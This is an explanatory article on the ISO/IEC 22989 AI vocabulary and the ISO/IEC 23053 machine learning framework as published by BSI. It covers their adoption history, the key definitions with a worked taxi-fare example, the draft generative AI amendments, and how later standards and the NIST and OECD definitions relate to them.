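# ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053: the AI vocabulary and machine learning framework standards as published by BSI

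## How two international AI standards became British Standards

ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 are international standards on artificial intelligence (AI), both published in 2022. The first defines the terms that engineers, buyers and regulators use for AI systems and explains the concepts behind them. The second describes the parts of an AI system that uses machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from data or experience. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes both in the United Kingdom. Their titles are *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* and *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)*, and BSI's current editions are numbered BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023 and BS EN ISO/IEC 23053:2023.

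The letters in those numbers identify the bodies that issued the text. ISO and IEC wrote it, the European standards bodies made it a European Standard (EN), and BSI made it a British Standard (BS). BSI adopted each text before the European bodies did, so each British Standard has had two numbers.

### The bodies and their committees

BSI, the UK's national standards body, represents the country in international and European standards work and publishes the national standards. *Formal AI Standardization* (Jones and Tan, 2023), a set of slides by two BSI managers, explains that the government appointed BSI to that role and that it holds a Royal Charter. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a worldwide federation of such national bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint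 committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053.

SC 42 dates from 2017. Its chair, Wael William Diab, recalled in ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022) that it started with two projects and just under a dozen participating national bodies. By the time of that interview, in December 2022, it had 52. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, holds the subcommittee's secretariat.)

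The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, which brings together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has its secretariat at the Danish standards body. JTC 21 writes its own standards, including those meant to support the EU AI Act. It also adopts finished texts from SC 42, and has adopted both ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053.

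### Identical adoption, step by step

In an identical adoption, a national or regional body publishes another body's standard with a new cover, number and foreword but the same text. Both documents were adopted this way twice, once in Britain and once in Europe.

BSI's catalogue gives 20 June 2022 as the date ISO and IEC published the machine learning framework. They published the vocabulary, on which the framework relies, a month later, on 19 July 2022.

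BSI then adopted each text directly from ISO and IEC. Its Standards Policy and Strategy Committee authorised BSI's 2022 edition of the framework on 31 August and that of the vocabulary on 30 September. The standards were then numbered BS ISO/IEC 23053:2022 and BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022, without "EN". The BSI catalogue gives the vocabulary's publication date as 31 October 2022. Adoption was optional at this stage because, according to Jones and Tan, BSI adopts all European Standards but only most international ones.

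CEN approved both texts as European standards on 26 June 2023, "without any modification" according to the endorsement notices. Unlike the ISO publication, this approval obliged every CEN member body to give the two texts the status of a national standard by December 2023, either by publishing an identical text or by formally endorsing it. Members also had to withdraw any conflicting national standard by the same deadline.

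BSI had little left to do, since it had been selling the same text for most of a year. It issued a corrigendum for each standard on 31 July 2023. A corrigendum normally corrects mistakes, but the only change recorded for each standard was from a BS ISO/IEC number to a BS EN ISO/IEC number. The 2023 editions still carry their 2022 authorisation dates.

| Step | 22989 (vocabulary) | 23053 (framework) |
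|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC publish | 19 July 2022 | 20 June 2022 |
| BSI authorises the British edition | 30 September 2022 | 31 August 2022 |
| CEN approves the European Standard | 26 June 2023 | 26 June 2023 |
| BSI renumbers the British edition | 31 July 2023 | 31 July 2023 |
| Deadline for all CEN and CENELEC members | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Some sources give other dates, but these don't change the order of events. The German supplier DIN Media lists BSI's framework under 8 August 2022, three weeks before the authorisation date that BSI printed in it. An Irish shop lists the renumbered BSI vocabulary under 17 July 2023, two weeks before the corrigendum. BSI's dates all fall on the last day of a month, so they are probably administrative, and copies may well have gone on sale earlier. The ISO cover inside the first British edition of the framework is dated 29 May 2022.

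Conflicting status labels are a bigger problem for anyone trying to cite the right document. BSI's catalogue has continued to show BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022 as "Current", while the supplier Document Center lists the same edition as superseded. ANSI's shop lists the 2022 BSI edition of the framework standard as "Historical". The 2023 numbers are the ones to cite, but a 2022 copy is not missing any change that BSI recorded in the renumbering.

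### What BSI adds to the text

BSI adds its own cover, number and ISBN to the ISO and IEC text, along with a page headed "National foreword", where it identifies the document as the UK implementation of the international text and names the British committee that took part in the work. The rest of the page is a disclaimer in which BSI gives no warranty that the content is adequate or accurate, advises readers to consider professional guidance, and warns that complying with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". The 2023 editions also contain the European cover and foreword.

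BSI adds no definition of its own, so the "British Standard definition" of an AI system is SC 42's, word for word. The supplier page for the ISO/IEC vocabulary lists identical adoptions in Japan, Poland, Australia and Norway. The British number is therefore weak evidence of a specifically British view of AI. It does show that BSI accepted the text as the national standard, and it lets people writing British contracts and tenders cite a domestic document.

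An Irish shop lists the British edition of the vocabulary at €395.12 before tax but offers the ISO and IEC text for free. At its April 2023 meeting in Berlin, SC 42 had supported a request for free access, according to the meeting highlights that ISO/IEC JTC 1 published.

Editions described as "identical" may still differ. The framework's annex starts on page 32 in the 2022 British edition and on page 34 in the 2023 one, but the clause headings are the same, so citing by clause number is safer than citing by page. CEN's listing for the vocabulary now cites a "Corrected version 2025-12" of the ISO text, while the European number still ends in 2023. ISO and IEC can evidently correct the wording without changing the number on the cover.

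### The UK's part in the drafting

In all four British editions, BSI uses the same stock sentence to name ART/1, its technical committee on artificial intelligence, as the committee responsible for UK participation. BSI will supply a list of the organisations on the committee on request, but the sentence does not indicate how much the UK contributed.

ART/1 is a mirror committee, which means it follows the work of SC 42 and JTC 21 and, according to BSI, feeds UK views into both. Its members are outside experts, and Jones and Tan say in their slides that expert committees write standards, not national standards bodies. They counted 118 members in 2023. About a quarter came from universities and research institutions, 18% from large companies, 14% from small and medium-sized companies and 6% from government, while 16% sat as individuals.

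ISO (2022) describes in its monthly bulletin how a draft becomes a published standard. A committee draft first circulates for study. National committees such as ART/1 collect and submit their members' comments, and the drafters work through them. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a Draft International Standard, which passes if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. A confirmation vote on a final draft can follow. Consensus, which does not require unanimity, means here that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue after a real attempt to reconcile the arguments.

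Each country has one vote in the ballot, however many experts it sends to the meetings, so the members of ART/1 have to agree on a position before BSI can vote. The public can also comment on drafts, such as the draft amendment to the framework on generative AI that BSI issued in August 2025. Diab reported that 35 countries voted on the vocabulary at the draft stage, but not how any of them voted.

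In September 2021, ten months before the vocabulary was published, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* stated that the UK, through BSI, was "leading the development of AI international standards in concepts and terminology", as well as in data, bias, governance implications and data life cycles. "Concepts and terminology" almost certainly refers to ISO/IEC 22989. The list does not include the machine learning framework.

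The strategy offers only limited support for this claim, because it was partly a promotional document and names no editor or clause. It also counts "four active AI projects" under UK leadership in one paragraph but lists five subjects in the next, so the list is not a plain inventory of projects. The AI Standards Hub's *The UK's National AI Strategy* repeats the claim almost word for word, but this is not independent confirmation, because the Hub was itself a product of the strategy and its page sets out the government's position. The UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the Hub's pilot, lists increasing the UK's contribution to global AI standards as one aim.

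A country usually leads an ISO project by supplying the project editor, who holds the draft and works comments into it, or the convenor of the working group. In resolutions from its October 2024 meeting, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed Yongju Park of Korea as editor of a proposed document on the ethics of AI applications, and noted that Germany and the United Kingdom objected while Australia abstained. Evidence of this kind would settle the British role in the vocabulary, but neither the strategy nor BSI's forewords provide it, and they don't connect any definition with a British proposal or comment.

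The claim that the UK led work on the vocabulary therefore rests on the government's statement. It may well be right, but an editor has to carry out the committee's decisions, and a country can lead a project without having written any particular sentence in it. There is even less public evidence about the UK's part in the framework. ART/1 took part, but the forewords and the strategy don't show what it changed.

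### BSI in Europe after Brexit

The United Kingdom left the European Union in January 2020, and the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is not UK law. BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, which are associations of national standards bodies, not EU institutions, and have long had members from outside the EU. The 2023 forewords list 34 countries whose standards organisations must implement the two European Standards. Seven of them are outside the EU: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

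Membership gives BSI a seat in JTC 21, where ART/1 supplies the British view, and a vote on European Standards. Since 2023, however, EU rules have allowed only the national bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries to vote on adopting standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law. This limit matters for AI, though British experts can still help to draft those standards. Jones and Tan described the UK as leading on "key development areas" in JTC 21, citing the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems as their example.

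In return, BSI has to publish the standards that CEN and CENELEC approve. A European Standard that JTC 21 writes for the AI Act will therefore also become a British Standard, even though the Act does not apply in the UK. British companies need not follow it unless a contract or another law requires them to. Following it can bring a legal advantage under the Act, but only in the EU.

European adoption changed the reference numbers of the vocabulary and framework standards but not their wording. In 2022, BSI could have withdrawn either standard or published a different British AI vocabulary alongside it. It can now do neither while it remains a member of the European standards bodies, because the rule that required BSI to implement the two standards also forbids national standards that conflict with them.

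## The vocabulary and the machine learning framework

ISO/IEC 22989 is about 60 pages long. Its third clause contains the definitions. The standard also lists the parties involved with an AI system and describes the stages of a system's life, from first idea to withdrawal. ISO/IEC 23053 adopts the definitions through a normative reference, which makes them part of its own text.

### Artificial intelligence and AI systems

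ISO/IEC (2022) define artificial intelligence only as a discipline, the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". AI is therefore a field, like chemistry, and a product is called an AI system rather than "an AI". An AI system is an engineered system that produces outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The examples of outputs are content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions.

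The second definition matters most in practice, and it is very wide. Read literally, it covers a spreadsheet in which an accountant has typed the formulas for income tax. Somebody engineered the spreadsheet, it produces an output, and a person chose the objective. The list of outputs begins with "such as", so a tax bill need not be a forecast or a recommendation to count. A note adds that the system can use AI techniques to develop a model, but "can" does not make this a requirement. Requiring a model would exclude little anyway, because the vocabulary defines a model as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, process or data, and the formulas represent the tax rules.

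SC 42 presumably did not intend that result. Limiting the definition to the kind of thing AI researchers build would be circular, because the vocabulary defines the discipline by reference to AI systems. The definition is broad because the vocabulary also covers symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and expert systems, which apply knowledge supplied by human specialists. Once hand-written rules count, no clear line separates a large expert system from a small spreadsheet. The EU AI Act's definition, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) repeats, adds that the system must infer how to generate its outputs. A contract that relies on the ISO and IEC definition alone needs a further test of its own.

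The entry for artificial general intelligence is similarly loose, covering any AI system that handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance". A general-purpose chatbot arguably meets this definition already. ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can.

### Agents and autonomy

ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as something automated that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. A program that scores a loan application when a clerk submits one is an AI system but not an agent, because it does not monitor anything or act on the score.

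A thermostat is an AI agent under the vocabulary's definition. It is "automated" because it runs without human intervention under specified conditions, and it measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off to reach the set temperature. The householder chooses that goal, but the vocabulary doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals, and ISO/IEC disclaim in the introduction any intention to anthropomorphize AI systems. The definition excludes a loan-scoring program, but it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a language model that spends a day writing and testing software, which is also an AI agent.

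The standard uses a separate term, autonomy, for the ability to choose a goal. An autonomous system is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. This is much stricter than ordinary usage. Under this definition, a driverless taxi that picks its own lane but cannot change its purpose is automated, not autonomous, and the standard's section on such cars is headed "Automated vehicles".

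### Algorithm, model, training and prediction

A machine learning algorithm is a procedure that determines a model's parameters from data, according to given criteria. Parameters are internal values that affect how the model computes its output. Training uses the algorithm and training data to find or improve those values. The result is the machine learning model, a mathematical construct that turns new input into predictions. ISO's *Machine learning (ML)*, an explainer for general readers, describes the model as "an end product" and the algorithm as the technique for training it.

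The vocabulary illustrates these terms with a straight line, y = a + bx, which becomes y = 3 + 7x after training. Suppose x is the length of a taxi ride in kilometres and y is the fare in pounds, and that a developer has records of three rides: (0, 3), (1, 10) and (2, 17). The first passenger got in and changed their mind. Linear regression by least squares looks for the values of a and b that minimise the sum of the squared errors:

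(3 − a)² + (10 − a − b)² + (17 − a − 2b)²

The average distance is 1 and the average fare is 10. The slope is therefore b = [(−1)(−7) + (0)(0) + (1)(7)] / (1 + 0 + 1) = 14/2 = 7, and the intercept is a = 10 − 7 × 1 = 3. The line passes through all three points, so the error is zero. For a 4-kilometre ride, the model returns a fare of 3 + 7 × 4 = 31.

The taxi firm could have obtained the same formula by copying its printed tariff into a program. That program would also return £31 and would be an AI system under the definition, for the same reasons as the tax spreadsheet. But it would not involve machine learning, because the 3 and the 7 would come from the tariff rather than from training.

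Training sets the parameters that inference uses. The vocabulary defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", and a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. Working out the £31 fare is an inference, and so is working out a tax bill from a rule and a salary, so requiring inference in this sense would not exclude the spreadsheet either.

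A prediction is the "primary output of an AI system" when the system receives input data or information. The £31 fare is both a prediction and an inference, because ISO/IEC use "inference" for both the process and its result. Recommendations, decisions and actions can follow a prediction. After predicting the fare, for example, the app recommends a cheaper pick-up point and books the car.

The notes to this entry say that a prediction need not concern the future, and give translating a text, creating a synthetic image and diagnosing a past power failure as examples. This usage comes from statistics, where predicting a value means estimating something unknown from something known. A translation system, for example, estimates the English sentence from the French one. The vocabulary doesn't use the word this way everywhere, though, since a note on "task" lists predictions and translations as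 if they were different things.

### Trustworthiness

The vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Trustworthiness includes several narrower properties, three of which are easy to confuse. A reliable system behaves consistently and as intended, as the fare estimator does if it gives sound quotes on ordinary weekdays. A robust system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances, so the estimator's quotes would stay just as accurate during a snowstorm or a rail strike. A resilient system returns to working order quickly after an incident, as the estimator does if it is back in service ten minutes after its server fails. No system can maintain its performance under literally any circumstances, so in practice an assessor has to state which ones matter.

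A system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its operation, for instance by suspending automatic quotes. It is explainable if it can express the important factors behind a result in terms people understand. The fare model is easy to explain because each fare is £3 plus £7 for each kilometre. This kind of explanation gives the reason for a result without claiming that the result was the best one.

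Predictability means that stakeholders can make reliable assumptions about a system's output. A model that always quotes £5 too much is predictable, even though its quotes are wrong. Transparency concerns information reaching the people who need it. The vocabulary defines it separately for organisations, which should communicate their relevant activities and decisions, and for systems. If a company publishes full documentation for a neural network whose individual results nobody can explain, the system is transparent but not explainable.

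Bias is a systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others. The definition is neutral, so it covers a model that charges more for longer rides, which nobody would object to. Charging more for the same ride from a poorer district is also bias and may well be unfair, but that needs a separate argument. None of these definitions includes a measurement or a pass mark. Two parties to a contract can use them to agree on what a term means, but not on how much of the property to require.

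### Roles and the life cycle

The vocabulary groups the parties involved with an AI system by what they do. An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI systems. An AI provider supplies such products or services to others, and an AI customer uses them or passes them on to its own users. AI partners offer supporting services, and AI subjects are the people and organisations that a system affects. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), an identical adoption, divides these roles further. Providers include platform providers, and partners include system integrators, data providers, auditors and evaluators. Policy makers and regulators are listed separately as "relevant authorities".

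In the taxi example, the software company that trains the estimator is the producer, the platform that sells access to it is the provider, and the taxi firm is the customer. A firm that supplies old trip records is a partner. The passenger who receives the quote is a subject, whether or not they know an AI system produced it. One organisation can have several roles. If the taxi firm builds the estimator and runs it for its own drivers, it is both producer and customer, and a contract that assigns duties by role has to allow for this overlap.

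The life cycle starts with inception, when someone decides to turn an idea into a system and works out its objectives, requirements and risks. Design and development follow, then verification and validation, which check the system against its requirements and its intended use. Deployment is next, followed by operation and monitoring. The remaining stages in the contents list of BSI's edition are continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement.

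Continuous validation matters most for systems that keep learning in use, because the model may have changed since it was tested before release. During re-evaluation, the firm checks whether the objectives and requirements still hold. If the city imposes a new tariff, the fare model will still work as its developer intended, but every quote will be wrong. The firm can then retire the model or retrain it, which returns the system to the development stage. An annex maps these stages to the life cycle used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also publishes AI principles.

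### The machine learning framework

ISO/IEC 23053 describes a machine learning system under four headings: task, model, data and tools. The task is the kind of problem to solve. BSI's edition lists regression (estimating a continuous quantity), classification (assigning classes), clustering, anomaly detection and dimensionality reduction, and allows for others. The tools comprise data preparation, categories of algorithm, optimisation methods and evaluation metrics. An engineer can use these headings to describe systems as different as a language model and a fare estimator, and a buyer can use them to ask each supplier the same questions.

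The framework then sorts learning approaches by what the algorithm learns from. Supervised learning uses data with labels, such as a ride with its fare. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels, for instance by grouping similar rides. Semi-supervised learning uses data both with and without labels. In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data itself, as when a developer hides a word in a sentence and trains the model to supply it. Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward. For example, a dispatching program might try different ways of sending out cars and earn a higher score when passengers wait less. Transfer learning adapts a model trained for one task to another.

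The last part of the framework is a pipeline of data acquisition, data preparation, modelling, verification and validation, deployment, and operation. It covers less than the life cycle because it starts after somebody has decided to build the system and has no stage for retirement.

The taxi example shows why the pipeline needs more than the three training points. The line y = 3 + 7x fits them exactly, but so does the curve y = 3 + 7x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. For a ride of 4 kilometres, the line predicts £31 and the curve predicts £55, and the training data cannot show which is the better model. A fourth ride, of 3 kilometres for £24, favours the line, which predicts £24, over the curve, which predicts £30. A developer who compares candidate models in this way is using the fourth ride as validation data. A fifth ride, of 5 kilometres for £38, can serve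 as test data, which are used to assess the final model and must not overlap with the training or validation data. The line is better than the curve at what the framework calls generalization, the ability to make correct predictions on input the model has not seen.

| Element | Term | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fare from a distance | Task (regression) | Task |
| (0, 3), (1, 10), (2, 17) | Training data, with the fares as labels | Data; acquisition and preparation |
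| Linear regression by least squares | Machine learning algorithm | Tools |
| Calculating the 3 and the 7 | Training (supervised) | Modelling |
| 3 and 7 | Parameters | Model |
| y = 3 + 7x | Machine learning model | Model |
| (3, 24) | Validation data | Data; modelling |
| (5, 38) | Test data | Data; verification and validation |
| 4 | Input data | Data; operation |
| 31 | Prediction | Operation |

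"Validation" has two meanings in these standards. Validation data help a developer choose a model, while the validation stage checks whether the system suits its intended use. The framework sometimes uses terms more loosely than the vocabulary does. The introduction to BSI's edition of the framework describes machine learning systems as arising from "the optimisation of algorithms to fit to training data". Under the vocabulary's definitions, however, the algorithm optimises the model's parameters to fit the data.

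### Generative AI and the draft amendments

ISO and IEC published the two standards a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The texts don't exclude generative AI, since the outputs of an AI system include "content" and a synthetic image counts as a prediction. But the vocabulary has no entry for generative AI, foundation model, large language model, prompt or token. It also doesn't define self-supervised learning, the usual first step in training a language model, although the framework has a section on it.

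SC 42 drafted an amendment on generative AI for each standard, and national bodies voted on both between 25 August and 17 November 2025. BSI issued the vocabulary draft for comment on the day voting opened. That draft, which CEN processed in parallel, adds about twenty definitions. It defines a generative AI system as one whose techniques and models "aim to generate new content", which includes new ways of expressing existing information. Machine translation would therefore count as generative AI, though its output would still be classed as a prediction. The draft defines a foundation model as an AI model that "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks", and a note adds that these uses need not be generative.

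The draft also covers diffusion models and retrieval-augmented generation. Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from data and are often used to make images. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's input. The draft describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), a catalogue entry for the same draft, lists hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection among its topics.

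Some of the proposed definitions need more work. The draft calls a token a "unit of content that an AI model treats as semantically meaningful", but language models routinely split words into fragments that mean nothing by themselves. It defines a prompt as an input that gives "overarching instructions on how to process the input", which fits the standing instructions a company writes for its chatbot better than a user's question about the capital of Peru. The draft has two entries for "transformer", the type of neural network behind most language models, and the second requires both an encoder and a decoder, though many well-known language models have only a decoder. One cross-reference for self-supervised learning leads to the entry for large language models. Comment periods exist to catch such faults. The draft does not change the definitions of AI system and AI agent, so they would still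 cover the spreadsheet and the thermostat.

The framework's amendment is five pages long, compared with twelve for the vocabulary's. The vocabulary draft refers readers to the framework for more on self-supervised learning and on generative adversarial networks, in which one part of a network creates samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

Neither amendment appears to have been published by December 2026. In the first half of 2026, CEN listed both the vocabulary and framework amendments as "Not Published", with publication planned for 17 March 2027. Until publication, the proposed definitions can change, and nobody may cite them as part of an International Standard. ISO/IEC have also registered a second amendment to the vocabulary.

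The "Corrected version 2025-12" now in CEN's title for the vocabulary refers to a new printing of the French text, ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information* (2022). Its foreword lists only corrections to the translation from English. The new printing is unrelated to generative AI, and the English definitions, including those in BSI's edition, are the same as in 2022.

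## Why later standards and policy needed shared definitions

A common AI vocabulary is useful because an organisation often has to follow several standards at once, and it can combine their requirements only if the important words mean the same thing in each. The easiest way to ensure this is to put the definitions in one document and have the other standards cite it.

SC 42 clearly expects organisations to combine its standards. If the taxi firm runs its own fare estimator, it can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), for requirements on organising its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on the estimator's risks, and ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), covers building, running and retiring it. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to assess the estimator's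 effects on individuals and society, and has separate annexes on using it with 42001 and 23894.

The word "risk", for example, has different meanings in different standards. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, counts both good and bad deviations from an organisation's objectives as risks, while some other standards, such as those on safety, count only bad outcomes. The chance that the estimator brings in twice as many bookings as planned is therefore a risk under ISO 31000 but not under a safety standard. ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges in a note that the difference "can often cause confusion".

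The firm could still combine standards that define a term differently by keeping both meanings and converting between them. But the work of converting grows quickly with the number of standards. If n standards each have their own vocabulary, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 10 for five standards and 190 for twenty. Nobody uses every pair together, but even if only a quarter of them matter, twenty standards require nearly fifty comparisons. With a common vocabulary, they need twenty references, one for each standard.

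The introduction to BSI's edition of the vocabulary instead gives two market-related reasons for standardising terms: more people will understand and adopt the technology, and buyers will be able to compare products on properties such as robustness, safety and privacy. Only the scope clause mentions "the development of other standards", the area where the vocabulary's influence is easiest to document.

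### Citations in later standards

All four of these later standards list ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, as does ISO/IEC 8183 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which describes the life cycle of the data that AI systems use. Two of the five, ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 42005, also list ISO/IEC 23053. None of the five has its own definition of an AI system, though three add other terms.

| Standard | Definitions taken over by reference | Definitions added |
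|---|---|---|
| 42001 (management systems) | 22989 | Management terms, such as "organization" and "interested party" |
| 23894 (risk) | 22989, ISO 31000, ISO Guide 73 | None |
| 5338 (life cycle processes) | 22989, 23053 and two engineering standards | One, from an older ISO/IEC vocabulary |
| 42005 (impact assessment) | 22989, 23053 | Nine in the final draft |
| 8183 (data life cycle) | 22989 | None |

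The additions mostly fill gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 includes management terms because it follows the structure and common definitions that ISO uses for all its management system standards, including those on quality and security. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 has five definitions of its own, including "sensitive use" and "restricted use", and four adapted from other documents. According to the source note for "intended users", the drafters replaced "people" with "people or information systems", so the intended user of an AI system can be another piece of software.

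The five standards cite the vocabulary in two ways. ISO/IEC 42001, 23894 and 5338 cite the 2022 edition specifically, so only that edition applies. ISO/IEC 42005 and 8183 give no year, so the latest edition applies, with any amendments. Once ISO and IEC publish the generative AI amendment, its definitions will apply automatically in 42005 but not in 42001. The taxi firm would then be using two versions of the vocabulary, though this might make little difference to it, since the draft amendment doesn't change the definition of an AI system.

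SC 42 wrote all five documents, so the five-out-of-five count is evidence of a consistent drafting practice in one subcommittee, not of independent demand. A citation also doesn't guarantee that drafters keep to the definitions. ISO/IEC 5338 adopts the vocabulary, but it calls AI systems "potentially autonomous" because they can make "automated, complex and fast decisions", which is automation, not autonomy, under the vocabulary's definitions.

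### The NIST and OECD definitions

Policy bodies have borrowed from the vocabulary more selectively. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, six months after ISO and IEC published the vocabulary. The framework credits its definition of an AI system to ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. The OECD then revised its own definition in November 2023.

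| | ISO/IEC 2022 | OECD 2019 | NIST 2023 | OECD 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Engineered | Machine-based | Engineered or machine-based | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Given | Explicit or implicit |
| Examples of outputs | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
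| Must infer how to generate outputs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Varying levels | Varying levels |

NIST's definition of an AI system takes "engineered" from ISO and IEC and most of its other wording from the OECD. *Lineage Entries*, Aspen Digital's commentary on AI definitions, suggests that "machine-based" may be too narrow for a system that needs people to complete it, and that "engineered" might be broader. One possible example is a booking office where a clerk corrects every automatic quote. NIST's phrase "engineered or machine-based" allows for both readings.

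NIST also dropped "human-defined", which was in both of its sources, ten months before the OECD did. The OECD says it dropped the phrase because objectives can be implicit. Nobody explicitly programs all the objectives of a large language model like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a subset of the other outputs. ISO and IEC had included the word in 2022. The OECD also added that systems vary in how far they adapt after deployment, which covers products such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

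The OECD argues that governments need a definition of AI before they can regulate it, and that if they all use the same one, their rules can work together across borders. It hoped that its revised definition would encourage alignment with the European Union and Japan. The OECD was therefore offering governments its own definition as the common reference, not the ISO and IEC one.

ISO/IEC 22989 maps its AI system life cycle to the OECD's stages in Annex A, which is informative and so adds no requirements. NIST adapted its life cycle diagram from a later OECD publication. A company that has organised its records by one scheme can therefore use the OECD's stages to map them to another.

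The documents agree less on trustworthiness. NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, published in 2022, the same year as ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines robustness as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", which a real system can do, while ISO/IEC 22989 requires it under any circumstances. A fare estimator that performs well during snow and rail strikes but not during a city-wide power cut could be robust under the first definition but not the second.

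NIST later had to do the kind of conversion that a common vocabulary is supposed to avoid. In a document called a "crosswalk", it matches the contents of its own framework with those of ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications. NIST finds "some shared foundations" in ISO/IEC 22989 but no exact match on trustworthiness. Its list includes safety and privacy, for which the table shows no counterpart in 5339, and omits controllability and predictability, which 5339 covers.

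There is little evidence that UK policy uses the standards, and clear examples of a department or regulator citing ISO/IEC 22989 in its own guidance are hard to find. The AI Standards Hub lists the vocabulary in its database. It also compiled the framework's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, and that entry shows no use cases. These entries help people find the standards, but they don't show a public body relying on the definitions. The 2021 *National AI Strategy* came too early to cite the finished text.

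### Objections to a common vocabulary

The vocabulary defines an AI system so broadly that the definition covers a tax spreadsheet and can't settle whether a given product is AI in any useful sense. One defence is that each later standard sets its own limits. This works for ISO/IEC 42001, where an organisation determines the scope of its management system and ISO and IEC expect it to concentrate on features unique to AI. If the taxi firm includes a spreadsheet unnecessarily, it wastes some effort.

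The answer works less well for 5338, which lets users apply ordinary software processes to any part of an AI system that is "traditional software". Users first have to identify those parts, but 5338 also covers models that people build from their own knowledge, including models with explicitly engineered calculations. That description fits a program containing the printed taxi tariff, as well as much traditional software.

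The OECD's requirement that a system "infers" may not solve this problem. The OECD explains that a system infers when it computes an output by passing its input through models and algorithms, and that the input can include rules. The tariff program arguably does this. The OECD (2024) clarified the revised definition in a separate memorandum, which suggests that the one-sentence definition was not clear enough on its own.

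Definitions also go out of date, and revising them can take years. ISO and IEC can amend the vocabulary, but the generative AI amendment is planned for more than four and a half years after the original. The OECD took four and a half years to revise its 2019 definition. Much of the vocabulary should last, since terms such as "training data" and "parameter" apply to a language model as well as to a fare estimator. "Human-defined objectives" is harder to apply to a language model. A broad reading can cover one, because people choose the training text and give the feedback, but the OECD decided not to rely on such a reading.

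Even when two organisations agree on a definition, they can measure the property differently. For example, a supplier might offer a taxi firm two fare estimators, each tested on ten rides. The first is wrong by £1 every time, while the second is exactly right nine times and wrong by £20 once. The first is better if the supplier measures accuracy by average error (£1 against £2), but the second is better if the taxi firm counts exact quotes (nine against none). Both measures fit the definition of accuracy NIST uses, which is closeness to the true values.

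NIST names the lack of agreed ways to measure risk and trustworthiness as a problem in its own right, and warns that a developer's metrics may not match those of the organisation using the system. A common definition still helps, because it lets the supplier and the taxi firm see that they disagree about the measure and not about the meaning of "accuracy". But buyers also need a common test before they can compare the quality of products on the market, which is the benefit the vocabulary's introduction promises them.

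### Price and free access

The ISO and IEC text of ISO/IEC 22989 is free, so people can use its vocabulary without buying BSI's 74-page edition, which costs about €5.34 a page before tax at an Irish shop. The price is an obstacle mainly to those who need the British document itself or don't know about the free text.

In a report circulated by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), a joint ISO and IEC task force recommended keeping some information technology standards free, citing a need for people in the field to use "the same terms, frameworks etc." It also wanted to move the free downloads to the ISO and IEC webstores to promote sales of related standards. It proposed that amendments to free standards should be free too, which would cover the vocabulary's amendment on generative AI. National bodies would decide what to do on their own sites, so BSI could keep charging.

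The task force could not agree to remove wording that offers the free copies "for standardization purposes". Those who objected worried about commercial and educational use. This restriction fits badly with the vocabulary's introduction, which addresses "a wide audience including experts and non-practitioners".

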